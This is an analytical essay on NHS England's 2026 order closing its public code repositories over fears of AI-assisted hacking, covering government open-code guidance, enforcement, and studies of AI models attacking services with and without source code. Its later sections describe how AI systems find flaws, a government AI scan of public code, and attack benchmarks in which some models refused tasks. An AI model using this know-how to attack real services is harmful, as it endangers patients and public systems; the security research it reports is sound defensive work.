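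NHS England could try to keep some accountability without publishing its code, for instance by letting approved auditors and researchers read it privately. That would protect patients better than complete secrecy, but NHS England would choose who got access and might leave out someone with a grievance against it. Publishing also has a limit, because readers can't be sure that the published version is the one that is running.

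### A decision made in private

Critics objected to both the decision and how NHS England made it. In the OpenSSF article, Sal Kimmich and Simon John complained that NHS England had held no public consultation and published no threat model, which would set out who might attack, how, and what they would gain. They also saw no evidence that closing the repositories had taken any meaningful advantage away from attackers. The FSFE asked NHS England to publish SDLC-8 itself. Abed, who thought the order was right, shared part of this objection and called for a published assessment.

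NHS England can reasonably defend acting in April without a consultation or a detailed public threat assessment. An organisation that has just heard about serious flaws can't consult for three months before it acts, and a detailed assessment could help attackers. This defence weakens with time, because seven months later NHS England could publish a summary of its reasoning without naming any vulnerable systems.

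Without an official explanation, some people suspected other motives. On a forum for health-software developers, one person wondered whether fear of Mythos was the real reason for closing the code. Another suggested that an investigation of the Engineering Board and those who influence it might reveal conflicts of interest, and said that, as far as they knew, the board's membership was not public. Neither offered evidence. Eden guessed that someone at NHS England had believed the hype about Mythos and got "a bit panicked", which wouldn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith.

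### The letter, the petition and the information request

Beedell's petition on Parliament's website had 101 signatures in June, far fewer than the open letter's 2,000. It needs 10,000 for a government response and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate, and it closes on 10 December 2026. The gap suggests that the order angered people who work with software but that few other people noticed it.

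Eden also urged readers to write to their members of Parliament, and some did. In mid-May, one commented on Eden's blog that no reply had come yet. Neither Näder's November account nor the earlier press coverage mentions a minister answering questions in Parliament about the order. A written answer could easily have gone unnoticed, so this is only weak evidence that ministers stayed silent.

Eden's Freedom of Information request could settle more than the signatures, because any documents released might show whether NHS England had assessed the threat before acting and whether Harbuz's warning prompted the decision. Public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply, so a response was due around the start of June. However, the law allows more time in some cases and lets them withhold material on security grounds. It is unclear whether NHS England has replied. Kimmich and John mentioned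 in September that Eden had filed the request, and Näder's November article doesn't draw on any released documents.

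## The government's rule: open by default, with conditions

GDS responded on 14 May, three days after the deadline in SDLC-8, with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It did not name NHS England but mentioned recent reports of organisations restricting access to their code because of AI. According to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*, civil service technology leaders had been raising concerns with GDS.

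GDS rejects blanket closure, but it accepts more of NHS England's reasoning than Eden does. Eden called the guidance "brutal" and read it as a complete rejection of NHS England's position. GDS says that having the source code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up the search for flaws, and that AI may increase this advantage. It says the effect is greatest where a team maintains its software badly and is slow to fix it. That is probably true of much old NHS software.

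GDS and NHS England disagree about how large the advantage is. GDS calls it "usually incremental", because attackers can already probe a running website, feed a program random input until it breaks, or take the finished software apart. It argues that the risk depends much more on whether a flaw exists and how quickly the team fixes it. GDS gives no measurements to support this. It attributes part of the argument to "user research", which in government normally means interviewing and observing a service's users, so it seems to be relying on practitioners' experience rather than a test comparing attackers with and without the code.

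GDS therefore concludes that the advantage does not justify making everything private. It adds that copies of the code may already exist, that closure can create a false sense of security, and that it reduces reuse. GDS also worries about precedent, because any department could copy a justification as broad as "AI". If several did, there would no longer be a common policy.

### The four recommendations

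GDS first recommends that every publicly accessible system meet a minimum standard, whether or not its code is public. It then tells departments to keep code open by default and close it only sparingly and deliberately. A team that wants to close code must write a short threat model explaining who the attacker is, what publication gives them and how that realistically leads to harm. The exception should cover as little code as possible, have an end date and be reapproved from time to time. GDS doesn't say who should give the approval or how often.

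GDS's last recommendation is to fix flaws faster. It expects attackers to exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered, so teams should set deadlines for installing fixes, automate routine work and be able to respond quickly when an outsider reports a problem. Departments would need to do most of this work even if they ignored GDS's advice on openness, because it applies to closed code too.

### What the minimum standard requires

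The standard has seven parts:

- A named owner and a maintenance plan. A person or team answers for the repository and for the outside components it uses, and says how long they will support it. GitHub has a standard file for naming owners, called CODEOWNERS.
- A way to report flaws. Anyone who finds a vulnerability needs clear instructions and a mailbox that somebody reads, and the team needs a process for deciding which reports to deal with first.
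- No secrets or sensitive operational detail. The team uses tools that stop programmers from saving passwords by accident. It also removes things like internal server names, administrators' login pages and security thresholds if they would make an attack materially easier.
- Secure design. The team has evidence that it thought about attackers when it built the system, such as a threat model, and that it gives each account only the access it needs.
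- Automated checks. Tools look for outdated components, known vulnerabilities and stray secrets. Settings on the repository stop anyone from overwriting the main version of the code or adding a change that hasn't passed its tests.
- Deadlines for dealing with critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, with records showing that the team meets them.
- A safe arrangement for code that nobody maintains. The owner marks the repository as unmaintained and archives it, which on GitHub leaves it readable but prevents further changes. If a live service still runs on the code, the department either shuts the service down or finds someone to patch it.

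GDS says that none of this is new and that its existing guidance always assumed teams were doing it. The standard is less demanding than it looks in one respect, because teams agree their own deadlines. A team that promised to install critical fixes within 90 days, and did so, would meet the sixth requirement as written. Such a team could still have been unpatched when WannaCry struck, about two months after Microsoft released the fix.

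Even so, checking a large collection of code takes time. If each repository took two hours and 40 teams shared the work (both figures are guesses), NHS England's 950 or so repositories would take 1,900 hours, or a little over a week's work for one person on each team. Fixing any problems they found would add to that. Teams that wanted an exemption from SDLC-8 had one week to ask for it, so they could hardly have done this work first.

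### Fix it or retire it

A team must meet the minimum standard before it may ask for an exception to keep code closed because publishing it would create a "specific, credible route to harm". If a team falls short of the standard, its leaders must either find the people to run the system safely, perhaps by sharing staff with other teams, or retire the system and archive its code.

This order stops teams from using secrecy to avoid repairs. If a team could close its code because it was bad at patching, the teams with the worst-run systems would have the best case for secrecy, and outsiders could no longer see the code that most needed attention.

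The rule is hard to apply to a health service, though. Suppose a team needs six weeks to fix a serious flaw in a live appointment system. On a strict reading, the team can't use the exception because it doesn't yet meet the standard, even though hiding the code might help most during those six weeks. GDS's alternative is to retire the system, but that could harm patients too.

GDS doesn't say whether code that is already public should stay readable while a team fixes it. It calls the standard a minimum for making a repository public, which suggests that a team should hold back new code until it meets that minimum. For already published code, a short closure tied to a named flaw and a repair date would make sense. This would be much narrower than SDLC-8, and it would be hard to abuse if the repository had to reopen on that date unless someone approved an extension.

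*Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published three weeks later, suggests that many teams may be in this position. The MPs found that outdated and insecure systems were common across the public sector and that the government was not meeting the information security standards needed to keep the public's trust. They also thought the government had a vision for digital government but no detailed plan for delivering it. If they are right, many teams would fail GDS's minimum standard and need money for repairs, which the guidance doesn't provide. The findings support both NHS England's worry about slow repairs and GDS's view that slow repairs are the main problem.

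### The exception test on two examples

The following examples are illustrations, with invented details. In both, the team meets the minimum standard and makes its decision on 1 December 2026.

The first team maintains a library of web page components, such as buttons and forms, that many NHS websites use. The attacker is a criminal who wants to plant a malicious script in a page and steal what visitors type into it. Publishing the source code gives the attacker very little new information, because a visitor's browser has to download the finished buttons and forms to display them, and the attacker can study them there. The repository adds only the history of changes and perhaps some notes about bugs.

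An attacker would have to find a flaw in a component, find a live page where the flaw matters, and get people to visit that page, and could do all of this without the repository. Published fixes would still alert attackers to flaws in websites that are slow to update, but every website that installs the library receives the code anyway, so closing the repository would not keep a fix secret for long. The team can't describe a route to harm that depends on publication, so it leaves the library public. GDS asks for review dates only on exceptions, but a yearly check is sensible, so the team sets one for 1 December 2027.

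The second team runs a program that checks patients' claims for travel costs. It sends a claim to a member of staff if the amount is £60 or more, or if the same person has already claimed three times that month, and it pays the rest automatically. The attacker is a fraudster who files false claims and may know nothing about hacking. Publishing the code would reveal the exact limits. Without the code, the fraudster would have to find the limits by trial and error and risk being caught each time.

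A fraudster who knew the limits could file three claims of £59 a month under each false identity without a person looking at them. With 200 identities, that comes to £35,400 a month. The team therefore keeps the limits private and sets a review for 1 June 2027, or sooner if it changes the fraud checks. To keep the exception narrow, it moves the limits into a private file and publishes the rest of the program. The old limits would still be in the repository's history, so the team either changes the limits before publishing or publishes the code in a new repository without the history.

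Keeping fraud rules closed is not controversial. In *NHS goes to war against open source*, Eden, who opposes SDLC-8, quotes government guidance that gives anti-fraud code as an example of what a team may need to keep closed. UKAuthority, a public-sector technology news site, reported similar advice in an earlier version of the GDS guidance. The exception also has nothing to do with AI, since a fraudster can read a figure like "£60" in the code without using Mythos.

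The test deals less well with the risk that a model could combine details from hundreds of repositories. Each team would look at its own code, find no credible route to harm and publish it, and nobody would look at the whole collection. GDS partly covers this by telling teams to remove server names and similar details, which an attacker would most want to combine. GDS also doesn't forbid a threat model for a group of repositories, so NHS England could have written one for the systems it was most worried about.

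### Who has to make the case

Under GDS's rule, code stays public unless someone explains the harm that publishing it would do. SDLC-8 reverses that default, so code becomes private unless someone convinces the Engineering Board of an "exceptional need" to publish it.

SDLC-8 would protect the fraud limits without anyone writing a threat model. It would also make the component library private unless the library's team persuaded the board otherwise. The team might struggle, because saving other developers some work is a good reason to publish code but hardly an exceptional one. Proving that the library was harmless wouldn't help, since the quoted rule is about need rather than danger.

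GDS's threat model covers the harm from publishing code but not the benefit, so a team could close code that the public badly needs to check. SDLC-8, as quoted, covers only the benefit, so it closes code that is no use to an attacker. GDS's omission probably matters less, because GDS asks for narrow exceptions and expects most code to stay public.

When people are busy, the two rules lead to different mistakes with neglected repositories. Under GDS's default, a repository containing a password stays public until a scan or an outsider finds the password. If a repository contains a useful statistical method, it disappears from public view under SDLC-8, and probably nobody in the organisation notices. Exposing a password can be much more serious, but hiding useful code is likely to be far more common. GDS's rule therefore depends heavily on the automatic scans and named owners in its minimum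 standard, without which old mistakes would stay public.

### A department with its own rule

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, falls somewhere between the two. Under its *Open-Source Code Publishing Policy*, updated on 2 February 2026, before Mythos was announced, staff "should consider" publishing all of DWP's code. But they must not publish internal anti-fraud rules, private network addresses, vulnerabilities in DWP's systems or anything else an attacker could use against the department.

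Before publishing, a DWP team has to scan the code and its whole history for secrets, and check the outside components for known vulnerabilities. A security architect then looks for rules in the program, like the £60 limit, that somebody could exploit if they knew them. Someone with the right authority, who may belong to the project team, approves publication. Afterwards DWP monitors the code continuously, keeps a list of its public repositories and reviews each one at least once a year.

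Like NHS England under SDLC-8, DWP requires approval before publication. But its approver checks whether the code is safe to publish, while NHS England's board decides whether there is an exceptional need to publish it. A DWP team with a harmless library can therefore expect approval. DWP also keeps the decision close to the people who know the code, whereas NHS England sends all teams' requests to one board.

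DWP's policy adds paperwork to GDS's rule and also differs from it in substance. Staff only have to consider publishing, so a team could apparently decide against it without writing a threat model. DWP also bans publishing code that enforces security, which GDS's older guidance allows. A department can apparently differ from GDS's advice on details and still say, as DWP does, that it is following the government's standards. That claim would be much harder to make for SDLC-8, which reverses the default.

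### Does the guidance bind NHS England?

GDS wrote the document as guidance, and it gives GDS no way to make NHS England reopen a repository. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, Eden hoped that the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which oversees NHS England, would get NHS England to comply. If not, he suggested, GDS should reassert itself as an authority that can veto such decisions. This implies that GDS wasn't using a veto in May, if it had one.

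The standards behind the guidance carry more weight. The *Government Functional Standard* for digital work applies to departments and their arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations, such as NHS England, that a department oversees but doesn't run day to day. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice. Services "shall" follow the Service Standard, whose point 12 requires open code or a convincing explanation for keeping it closed. Following the Technology Code of Practice is only a "should".

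Eden therefore overstated the rule when he wrote that the Technology Code "insists" on open code. *The Technology Code of Practice* says departments should use it for all their technology projects and follow as many of its points as are practical. NHS England could argue that openness was no longer practical, but that would be harder to argue for point 12, because an explanation for "specific subsets" of code can't easily cover every repository an organisation owns.

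NHS England might also argue that SDLC-8 was a security decision, since the functional standard leaves the management of cyber security to a separate standard. I don't think much of this would survive scrutiny,

 because the guidance on point 12 already lets teams close particular pieces of code for security reasons. The functional standard also advises organisations to consult others before making decisions that affect them. Developers elsewhere in the NHS and at its suppliers reuse NHS England's code, and there is no public sign that it consulted them.

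Assessments are the main way of enforcing the Service Standard. According to the NHS service manual, DHSC assesses NHS services that handle more than 100,000 transactions a year, and their teams have to meet all 14 points. Other NHS teams follow the standard because it is "best practice". For central government as a whole, according to *Check if you need to meet the Service Standard*, a panel from across government assesses the largest services, while departments assess most of the others themselves.

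As a result, the duty to publish is weakest for much of the code that is safest to publish. A national booking service with millions of users must publish its new code, although attackers have good reason to study it. A library of page components or a script that produces statistics handles no transactions, so its team is only following best practice when it publishes. Assessors also look at a service while a team is building or changing it, so closing an old repository doesn't automatically trigger a new assessment.

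GDS had also just lost some of its influence, because most central spending checks ended on 1 April. Under the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), GDS still maintains the standards, tracks departments' performance and helps with the riskiest projects. The change is partly based on the principle that the people closest to a project should make the decisions about it. When GDS asked those people to follow a common rule on open code, six weeks after the checks ended, it had fewer ways to press them if they refused.

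In their September article for OpenSSF, Kimmich and John argue that NHS England has considerable independence from central digital governance and that enforcement of GDS's standards is inconsistent. NHS England already had good open-source policies, they say, but managers set them aside after an alarming briefing about AI. They conclude that a policy needs an authority that is able and willing to enforce it. Kimmich works for OpenUK, which promotes open technology, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on a preference for open source.

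They are less convincing when they say the guidance makes clear that a department's independence "has a limit". GDS may believe that, but a limit means little if nobody enforces it, and Näder found no sign of a reversal six months later. They also say GDS "explicitly prohibits" using closure to cover up poor maintenance, but GDS's wording is milder. GDS says closure is "not an appropriate mitigation" and calls it a warning sign.

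In the United States, the White House budget office required federal agencies to obtain statements from suppliers that they had developed their software securely. It withdrew the requirement as burdensome in January 2026, while work on the underlying security standard continued. Kimmich and John conclude that enforcement through paperwork is easy to abolish, even though guidance easily survives, and they would prefer evidence that a computer can check.

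A program can check parts of GDS's minimum standard, such as whether a repository names an owner, tells people how to report flaws and is scanned for secrets. It could also publish a list of every repository that changes from public to private. It would be much worse at judging whether a threat model is credible. Outsiders can run these checks only on public repositories, so NHS England would have to check its private ones and publish the results itself.

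New laws are unlikely to settle the matter. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on makers of digital products, but Kimmich and John note that it does not cover most public-sector code, and the UK is no longer a member of the EU. The UK's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before the House of Lords when they wrote. They describe it as dealing with reporting attacks and managing risks, so it might strengthen GDS's demand for faster repairs without requiring anyone to publish code.

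NHS England told Digital Health News in December 2025 that it followed the standards, so it can't easily claim now that they were never meant for it. SDLC-8 very probably conflicts with a requirement for NHS England's large services and with official advice for the rest. GDS can point this out, but DHSC is much better placed to act. Since 2022 the Health Secretary has had a general legal power to direct NHS England, and there is no public sign that a minister has used it here.

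### The planned abolition of NHS England

In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and merge its functions into DHSC by March 2027, subject to Parliament's approval, according to the *Health Bill abolishing NHS England equality impact assessment*. Ministers introduced the *Health Bill* on 14 May 2026, the day GDS published its guidance. The bill had not become law by late November, when the House of Lords was still considering amendments in committee, according to the list of papers on UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) page.

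After the merger, the code would belong to a government department, and NHS England's independence would no longer be a reason for treating it differently. The Health Secretary would answer directly to Parliament for the decision. But the merger would not by itself reopen any repositories, because the department would still have to withdraw SDLC-8 or let it lapse, and then change the settings on each one.

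That might not bring in a new decision-maker either. The witness list in the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2026) from 16 June names Rob Thompson as chief digital, data and technology officer of both DHSC and NHS England. The functional standard requires the senior officer in charge of an organisation's digital work to ensure that it complies with government policy. Thompson appears to have that responsibility in both organisations already, so DHSC doesn't have to wait for the merger to apply GDS's rule. It isn't publicly known whether Thompson approved SDLC-8.

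The merger could also make the minimum standard harder to meet. The government plans to halve the two organisations' combined staff by March 2028, and every repository needs an owner who will still be there after the cuts. NHS England itself says its open-source policies lapsed during the last reorganisation, in 2021.

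## How much public source code helps an attacker who has AI

GDS and NHS England agree that having the source code helps an attacker, but neither published a measurement of how much. In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, GDS calls the advantage "usually incremental".

Since then, two research groups have tested AI models on the same targets with and without the source code. In both tests, the models found about 40% more flaws when they had the code. But nearly two-thirds of all the flaws they found turned up without it.

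Much of the public argument has been about two other projects, in which people used AI to search government code and cheaply found hundreds of problems. These searches show that public code contains flaws, but not whether an attacker would have needed the code to find them.

### Looking for flaws with the code

Suppose a hospital has a website where patients read their letters, and each letter has a number. Someone with the source code can see what the site checks before it fetches a letter. If it checks only that the visitor has logged in, and not that the letter is theirs, any patient can read everyone else's letters by changing the number.

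A reader can also trace outside input, such as text typed into a search box, through the program. If the program pastes that text straight into a database command, a visitor may be able to type something that changes the command. Tracing the text is tedious when it passes through a dozen files, and human reviewers often lose track of it.

Programmers have long used automatic scanners, which quickly search code for patterns that often indicate a flaw. A scanner doesn't take into account what the program is for. It would probably miss the flaw in the hospital website, because code that fetches a letter for a logged-in patient looks normal. An AI model can check nearly as much code as a scanner and can also judge, to some extent, who should see a patient's letter.

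Ordinary scanners are already good at finding old passwords and keys in a repository's history, since many keys have a recognisable format. AI adds less here, though a model can help work out what a key gives access to.

### Looking for flaws without the code

An attacker can also easily find the flaw in the hospital website without seeing its code. Using a patient's account, they request one of that patient's letters and then change the number in the request. If someone else's letter appears, the website has the flaw.

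Suppose the program does check whose letter it is, except for letters imported from an old system, whose numbers have an unusual format. Anyone reading the code would see the exception, but someone without it would have to guess that the old letters exist and what their numbers look like, and might never do so. Source code probably helps most with flaws like this, where the website behaves properly in every case that an attacker without the code is likely to try.

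AI makes this kind of guessing more effective. A traditional tool sends a standard list of requests, whereas a model can use each reply to infer how the service works and choose its next request accordingly.

Fuzzing, a cruder method, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. It is good at finding crashes but bad at finding flaws that don't cause one, like the flaw in the hospital website. It can also miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers. The flaw that Mythos found in FFmpeg was 16 years old, according to *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can work out which input will reach a given part of a program. A model with the source code can reason backwards from a suspicious line to the input that reaches it, while a fuzzer finds that input mostly by trial and error.

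An attacker who has a copy of the finished program can also reverse-engineer it. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and usually strips out the names and comments that help people understand it. Specialists can reconstruct much of the logic, but the work is slow. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes an AI system that found 39 previously unknown flaws in compiled Windows software, which earned its makers $203,000 in rewards. General-purpose AI agents were nearly as good at finding flaws but struggled to confirm them until they had special tools for examining running programs.

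*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a single AI workflow that found flaws in Windows drivers, device firmware, the Linux kernel and web applications. Attackers can read the source of the Linux kernel but not of most Windows drivers.

Public source code probably helps an attacker more against a web service, such as a booking website, than against a phone app or a driver that anyone can download. A web service's main program stays on the owner's server and visitors receive only the pages, so an attacker without the source code has to learn about the rest by probing.

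Probing a service is also easier to detect than reading its source code. Thousands of odd requests may show up in the service's logs and set off an alarm, but its owner usually can't tell that someone has read a public repository with bad intentions. Source code could therefore help an attacker stay hidden even when it reveals no flaws beyond those that probing would find.

### The government's scan of its public code

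*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026 by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports the results of using AI models to scan the government's own public repositories. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department. Teams from nine government organisations scanned the code in weekly sessions over a month. They were given access to the models, built their own tools and worked with specialists from the NCSC and AISI.

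One team ran each repository through six AI stages, each of which checked the previous stage's output for mistakes. In one case, the system downgraded a finding after detecting a backup mechanism. After the six stages, a team member checked every line, confirmed that each problem was exposed, and removed false alarms.

Another team first ran ordinary scanners to produce a ranked list of possible problems. A model then read the source code to investigate them. A second AI stage tried to combine separate findings into a route an attacker could follow, and a third checked whether the findings were valid. This design comes closest to testing NHS England's worry that a model could assemble harmless-looking details into something dangerous.

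The third design turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for a model. Any team could then run the same checks on any repository without relying on the person who first worked out what to look for.

Together the teams reported 407 findings. The worst could have let an attacker get past a login, reach data or run their own code on a government machine. Some were new, and some were already known and covered by other protections. Departments dealt with all the critical ones, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models also traced flaws from one service into another, which the Centre said traditional scanners can't do.

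One critical flaw was in the automation attached to a repository for an important digital service. It could have let an outsider run code on the machine that ran the automation, steal secrets from it and perhaps take control of the repository. Outsiders could reach the automation because the repository was public, so making it private would have blocked them. This supports closure, though the risk had little to do with outsiders reading the code. The department could instead keep the code public and restrict what outsiders can trigger.

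The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That is a low price for a security flaw, but it excludes staff time. If each of the nine organisations sent three people for one day a week over four weeks, at £400 a day, their time would have cost £43,200. That would bring the total to £56,200, or about £138 per finding. If one finding in 20 was serious, each serious one would have cost about £2,800. The staffing, day rate and share of serious findings are guesses, because the government didn't publish them. The £32 figure also counts findings that the departments already knew about.

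An attacker doesn't need to write up 407 findings and can stop at the first one that works. But the government teams had the advantage of being able to ask colleagues how a system was set up, and the centre said the best findings still relied heavily on human expertise. Models produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and badly aimed runs wasted money on unimportant targets.

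The centre also found that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. With a well-designed process, many of the leading models scanned code about equally well. If models easier to get than Mythos could do much of the same work, the danger to public code was more immediate than the attention to Mythos implied, and some attackers may already have had a capable enough model.

A second pilot followed. The Cabinet Office said in October, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the two pilots had helped identify and fix more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, gives the totals as 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

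The government has not broken the 1,352 down by severity or department, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have let an attacker do real harm, or whether the search covered NHS England's code.

### ControlPlane's study and the problem of secrets

ControlPlane did a similar search from outside government. Kobie reports that its researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, used Claude Opus and Sonnet, which anyone can pay to use. He found problems in two-thirds of the 349 codebases.

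*Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reports more than 100 serious flaws, so many of the problems were probably minor.

It is unclear whether any of the code belonged to the NHS. There is no good reason to assume that NHS England's 950 or so repositories had problems at the same two-thirds rate, which would mean more than 600 with problems. A collection with many page layouts and inactive projects might have a lower rate because less of its code runs anywhere, or a higher one because fewer people maintain it.

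Nobody would have guessed the Planning Inspectorate's login credential by probing its website. For leaked secrets, access to the repository makes all the difference.

The unguarded letters in the hospital example are a flaw in the program's logic, not a secret. The flaw is in the running website whether or not the code is public, and reading the code is only one way to find it. Counting secrets and logic flaws together therefore makes it hard to tell how much public code helps an attacker. The government didn't say how many of its 407 findings were secrets.

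They also need different responses. A team that finds a leaked key has to cancel it, because anyone who copied it can still use it after the repository becomes private. SecurityBrief UK reports that 64% of the credentials confirmed as valid in 2022 by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding secrets, had still not been cancelled in 2026. GitGuardian also estimates that for about 46% of critical secrets, the company that issued them offers no way to check whether they still work, so teams have to judge from where they found the secret and what uses it.

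Private repositories do offer some protection when a programmer saves a key in the code by mistake. Only colleagues can see the key while the team finds and cancels it, whereas strangers running automatic searches may be first to find a key in a public repository. This is perhaps the best practical argument for keeping code private, and it was just as good before Mythos. Tools that stop programmers from saving keys would remove most of the problem without making any repositories private.

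### How each side can read the searches

A supporter of NHS England's order could point out that public repositories contain serious problems, and that a single researcher could find them with ordinary commercial models at a cost that was trivial by the standards of organised crime. Eden called the fears of AI hacking "unfounded" in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, but he wrote that in May, before either set of results, and it would be hard to defend now.

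Critics can reply that the searches also revealed the flaws to people who could fix them. The government chose public code partly because departments could share it with AI companies after very little extra review. OpenSSF argues that AI only speeds up the discovery of existing weaknesses, and that hiding the code leaves them in place. Both points are true, but hiding the code can still make a system safer if it keeps attackers from finding those weaknesses, even though they still need fixing.

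Some details count against the critics' argument. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre said the code had passed "extensive prepublication scrutiny", but AI found critical flaws in it within a month. The Planning Inspectorate's credential was publicly visible for a year and a half before anyone is known to have reported it. Public code lets outsiders find mistakes, but most government repositories may have no outsiders checking them. AI could help with this too, if people like Nesbitt-Smith can now use it to check hundreds of codebases that nobody would have read by hand.

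The lack of known exploitation slightly supports the critics' case, because someone would probably have noticed if the code had been a major source of attacks. But this record has the same weaknesses as the Covid app's.

Neither search had a comparison group, and nobody checked how many of the 407 flaws an attacker could have found without the source code. If the answer was most of them, closing the code would have protected very little, but if it was only a few, closing it might have protected a great deal, at least where no copies existed. Some of the flaws may also have been in code that no outsider could reach on a live service.

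Closing repositories would not have helped in October 2026, when the government ordered dozens of official websites offline because of a newly discovered defect (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The BBC and local councils were also hurrying to protect their services, so the defect was presumably in shared software.

### Tests on the same targets

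A few months after NHS England's order, the government published *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of open-source software and open-source AI. The team, led by the University of Greenwich, screened 14,561 academic records from 2020 to 2026 and found 43 that met their criteria. They also went through 172 documents from security agencies, standards bodies and similar organisations.

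The review found significant gaps in the evidence, especially on how developers of open-source AI govern their projects. Its summary mentions no comparison of attacks with and without source code. The review came out on 7 September, probably too early to include the two comparisons that appeared that month and the next.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closer to NHS England's situation. It uses 132 real logic flaws in open-source applications, all disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. In one case, a program for managing system logs checked the wrong person's permission, so an ordinary user could create an access key for an administrator's account. The request looked just like a legitimate one, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed the flaw.

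The researchers built a working copy of each application in an isolated environment. They removed names and other clues so that a model couldn't recall a published report of the flaw. Six AI systems then attacked every application twice. The first time, they had only the running program and an ordinary user's access. The second time, they also had a read-only copy of the source code. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5, and counted as a success only if a hidden check confirmed that the forbidden action had happened.

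*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 13 Android apps. Without the source code, the agents had the compiled app with its internal names scrambled, much as an attacker might download it. They attacked either through a malicious app on the victim's phone or remotely with an ordinary account. They had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt. One flaw they found let any app on a phone send a false location to a home-automation system, which could then unlock the owner's front door.

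| | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: successful attempts | 88 of 792 (11.1%) | 143 of 792 (18.1%) |
| Yang and colleagues: different flaws found | 41 | 58 |
| Zhang and colleagues: tasks with a success | 36 of 125 (28.8%) | 41 of 125 (32.8%) |
| Zhang and colleagues: different flaws found | 12 | 17 |

In both tests, the models found about 1.4 times as many different flaws with the source code as without it. The close match is partly luck, because the Android test involved so few flaws. In the first test, the models found 63 different flaws in total, 22 of them only with the source code. In the Android test, they found 7 of the 19 flaws only with the code. Hiding the code would therefore have stopped the models from finding a little over a third of the flaws, and perhaps fewer if they had been able to keep trying.

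Access to source code raised success rates by 63% in the test on running applications but by only 14% in the Android test. That fits the expectation that source code helps less when the attacker already has the compiled program, but the tests also differ in many other ways, including the time allowed and the kinds of flaw.

GDS's word "incremental" seems fair for phone apps. It understates the risk a bit for web services, where an attacker's chance of success rises meaningfully, from 11% to 18%. But these results don't support the idea that secrecy would stop AI attacks, since the models succeeded fairly often without the source code.

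Using a better model helped about as much as having the source code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 19.7% of its attempts without the code. GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, succeeded in 13.6% without the code and 21.2% with it. The two models ran in different software, so the comparison is rough. OpenSSF, citing AISI, says GLM 5.2 performs about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four months earlier. If downloadable models keep improving at that rate, hiding the code may offset less than a year of progress.

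### How far the results apply to the NHS

The gain from source code varied a lot between models. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's success rate more than doubled, from 11.4% to 25%, while Opus 4.8's rose from 19.7% to 26.5%. In the Android test, the two Claude agents did no better with the code than without it. However, one refused to carry out the attack in 25% of runs and the other in 42%. These refusals may have hidden a difference, and an attacker would choose a model that doesn't refuse.

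None of these results come from the strongest models. Yang and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra, but all 20 of its attempts ran into blocks. A stronger model might make better use of source code because it can process more of a large system at once. But the code might also help it less, because it is better at working out how a service behaves without seeing the code. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

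More time might also shrink the advantage of having the source code. When the researchers gave AI systems a bigger budget for ten difficult flaws, the systems succeeded five times without the code and three times with it. Eight successes are far too few to show that the code stopped helping, but they are a reason for caution in applying figures from 20-minute attempts to an attacker who can spend weeks attacking a hospital.

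Knowing the name of the software helped the models. On a selected group of 20 flaws, restoring the names and other clues raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. The models had apparently learned about many of these programs, and sometimes about their flaws, during training. NHS England's in-house services are much less well known, so models will have learned less about them. The results without names are therefore probably the better guide to such services, and they are also the ones in which source code made a clear difference.

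Memorization is a bigger problem for the Android test, because the apps were open source and the researchers did not make the same effort to disguise them. A model trained on an app's source code might retain some of it even when given only the compiled version, which would make access to the source look less useful than it is. NHS England's repositories were also public for years, so models may have learned something from them.

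Both tests also covered one application at a time, so they couldn't measure the risk of a model combining details from hundreds of repositories. The government's scan suggests that models can make such connections, but it didn't measure how much they add to an attacker's advantage. Neither test counted leaked passwords or checked whether reading the code helped the attacker avoid detection. These omissions probably make the advantage look smaller than it would be for a careful attacker facing a large organisation.

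### A test that would settle the question

NHS England could run a better test than either research group, because it owns both the code and the services. It could build isolated copies of a few dozen services, fill them with invented patients and ask the same models to attack each one under three conditions:

1. The model has only what any member of the public could get, such as the website, an ordinary account and any downloadable app.
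2. It also has the service's own repository, with working secrets removed.
3. It also has every other repository that NHS England has published.

Comparing the first two conditions would show what an attacker gains from a service's own code. Comparing the second and third would test NHS England's argument about combining details, an effect nobody has yet measured. Testers should search for leaked secrets separately, because one forgotten key could otherwise obscure the other effects.

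The set should include services whose code has never been public. A model can't have learned that code from GitHub during training, so the first condition would really be an attack without the source. The testers should also record how long each successful attack took, what it cost and whether the service's normal monitoring detected it. If source code mainly saves time, the gap should narrow as the models get more time.

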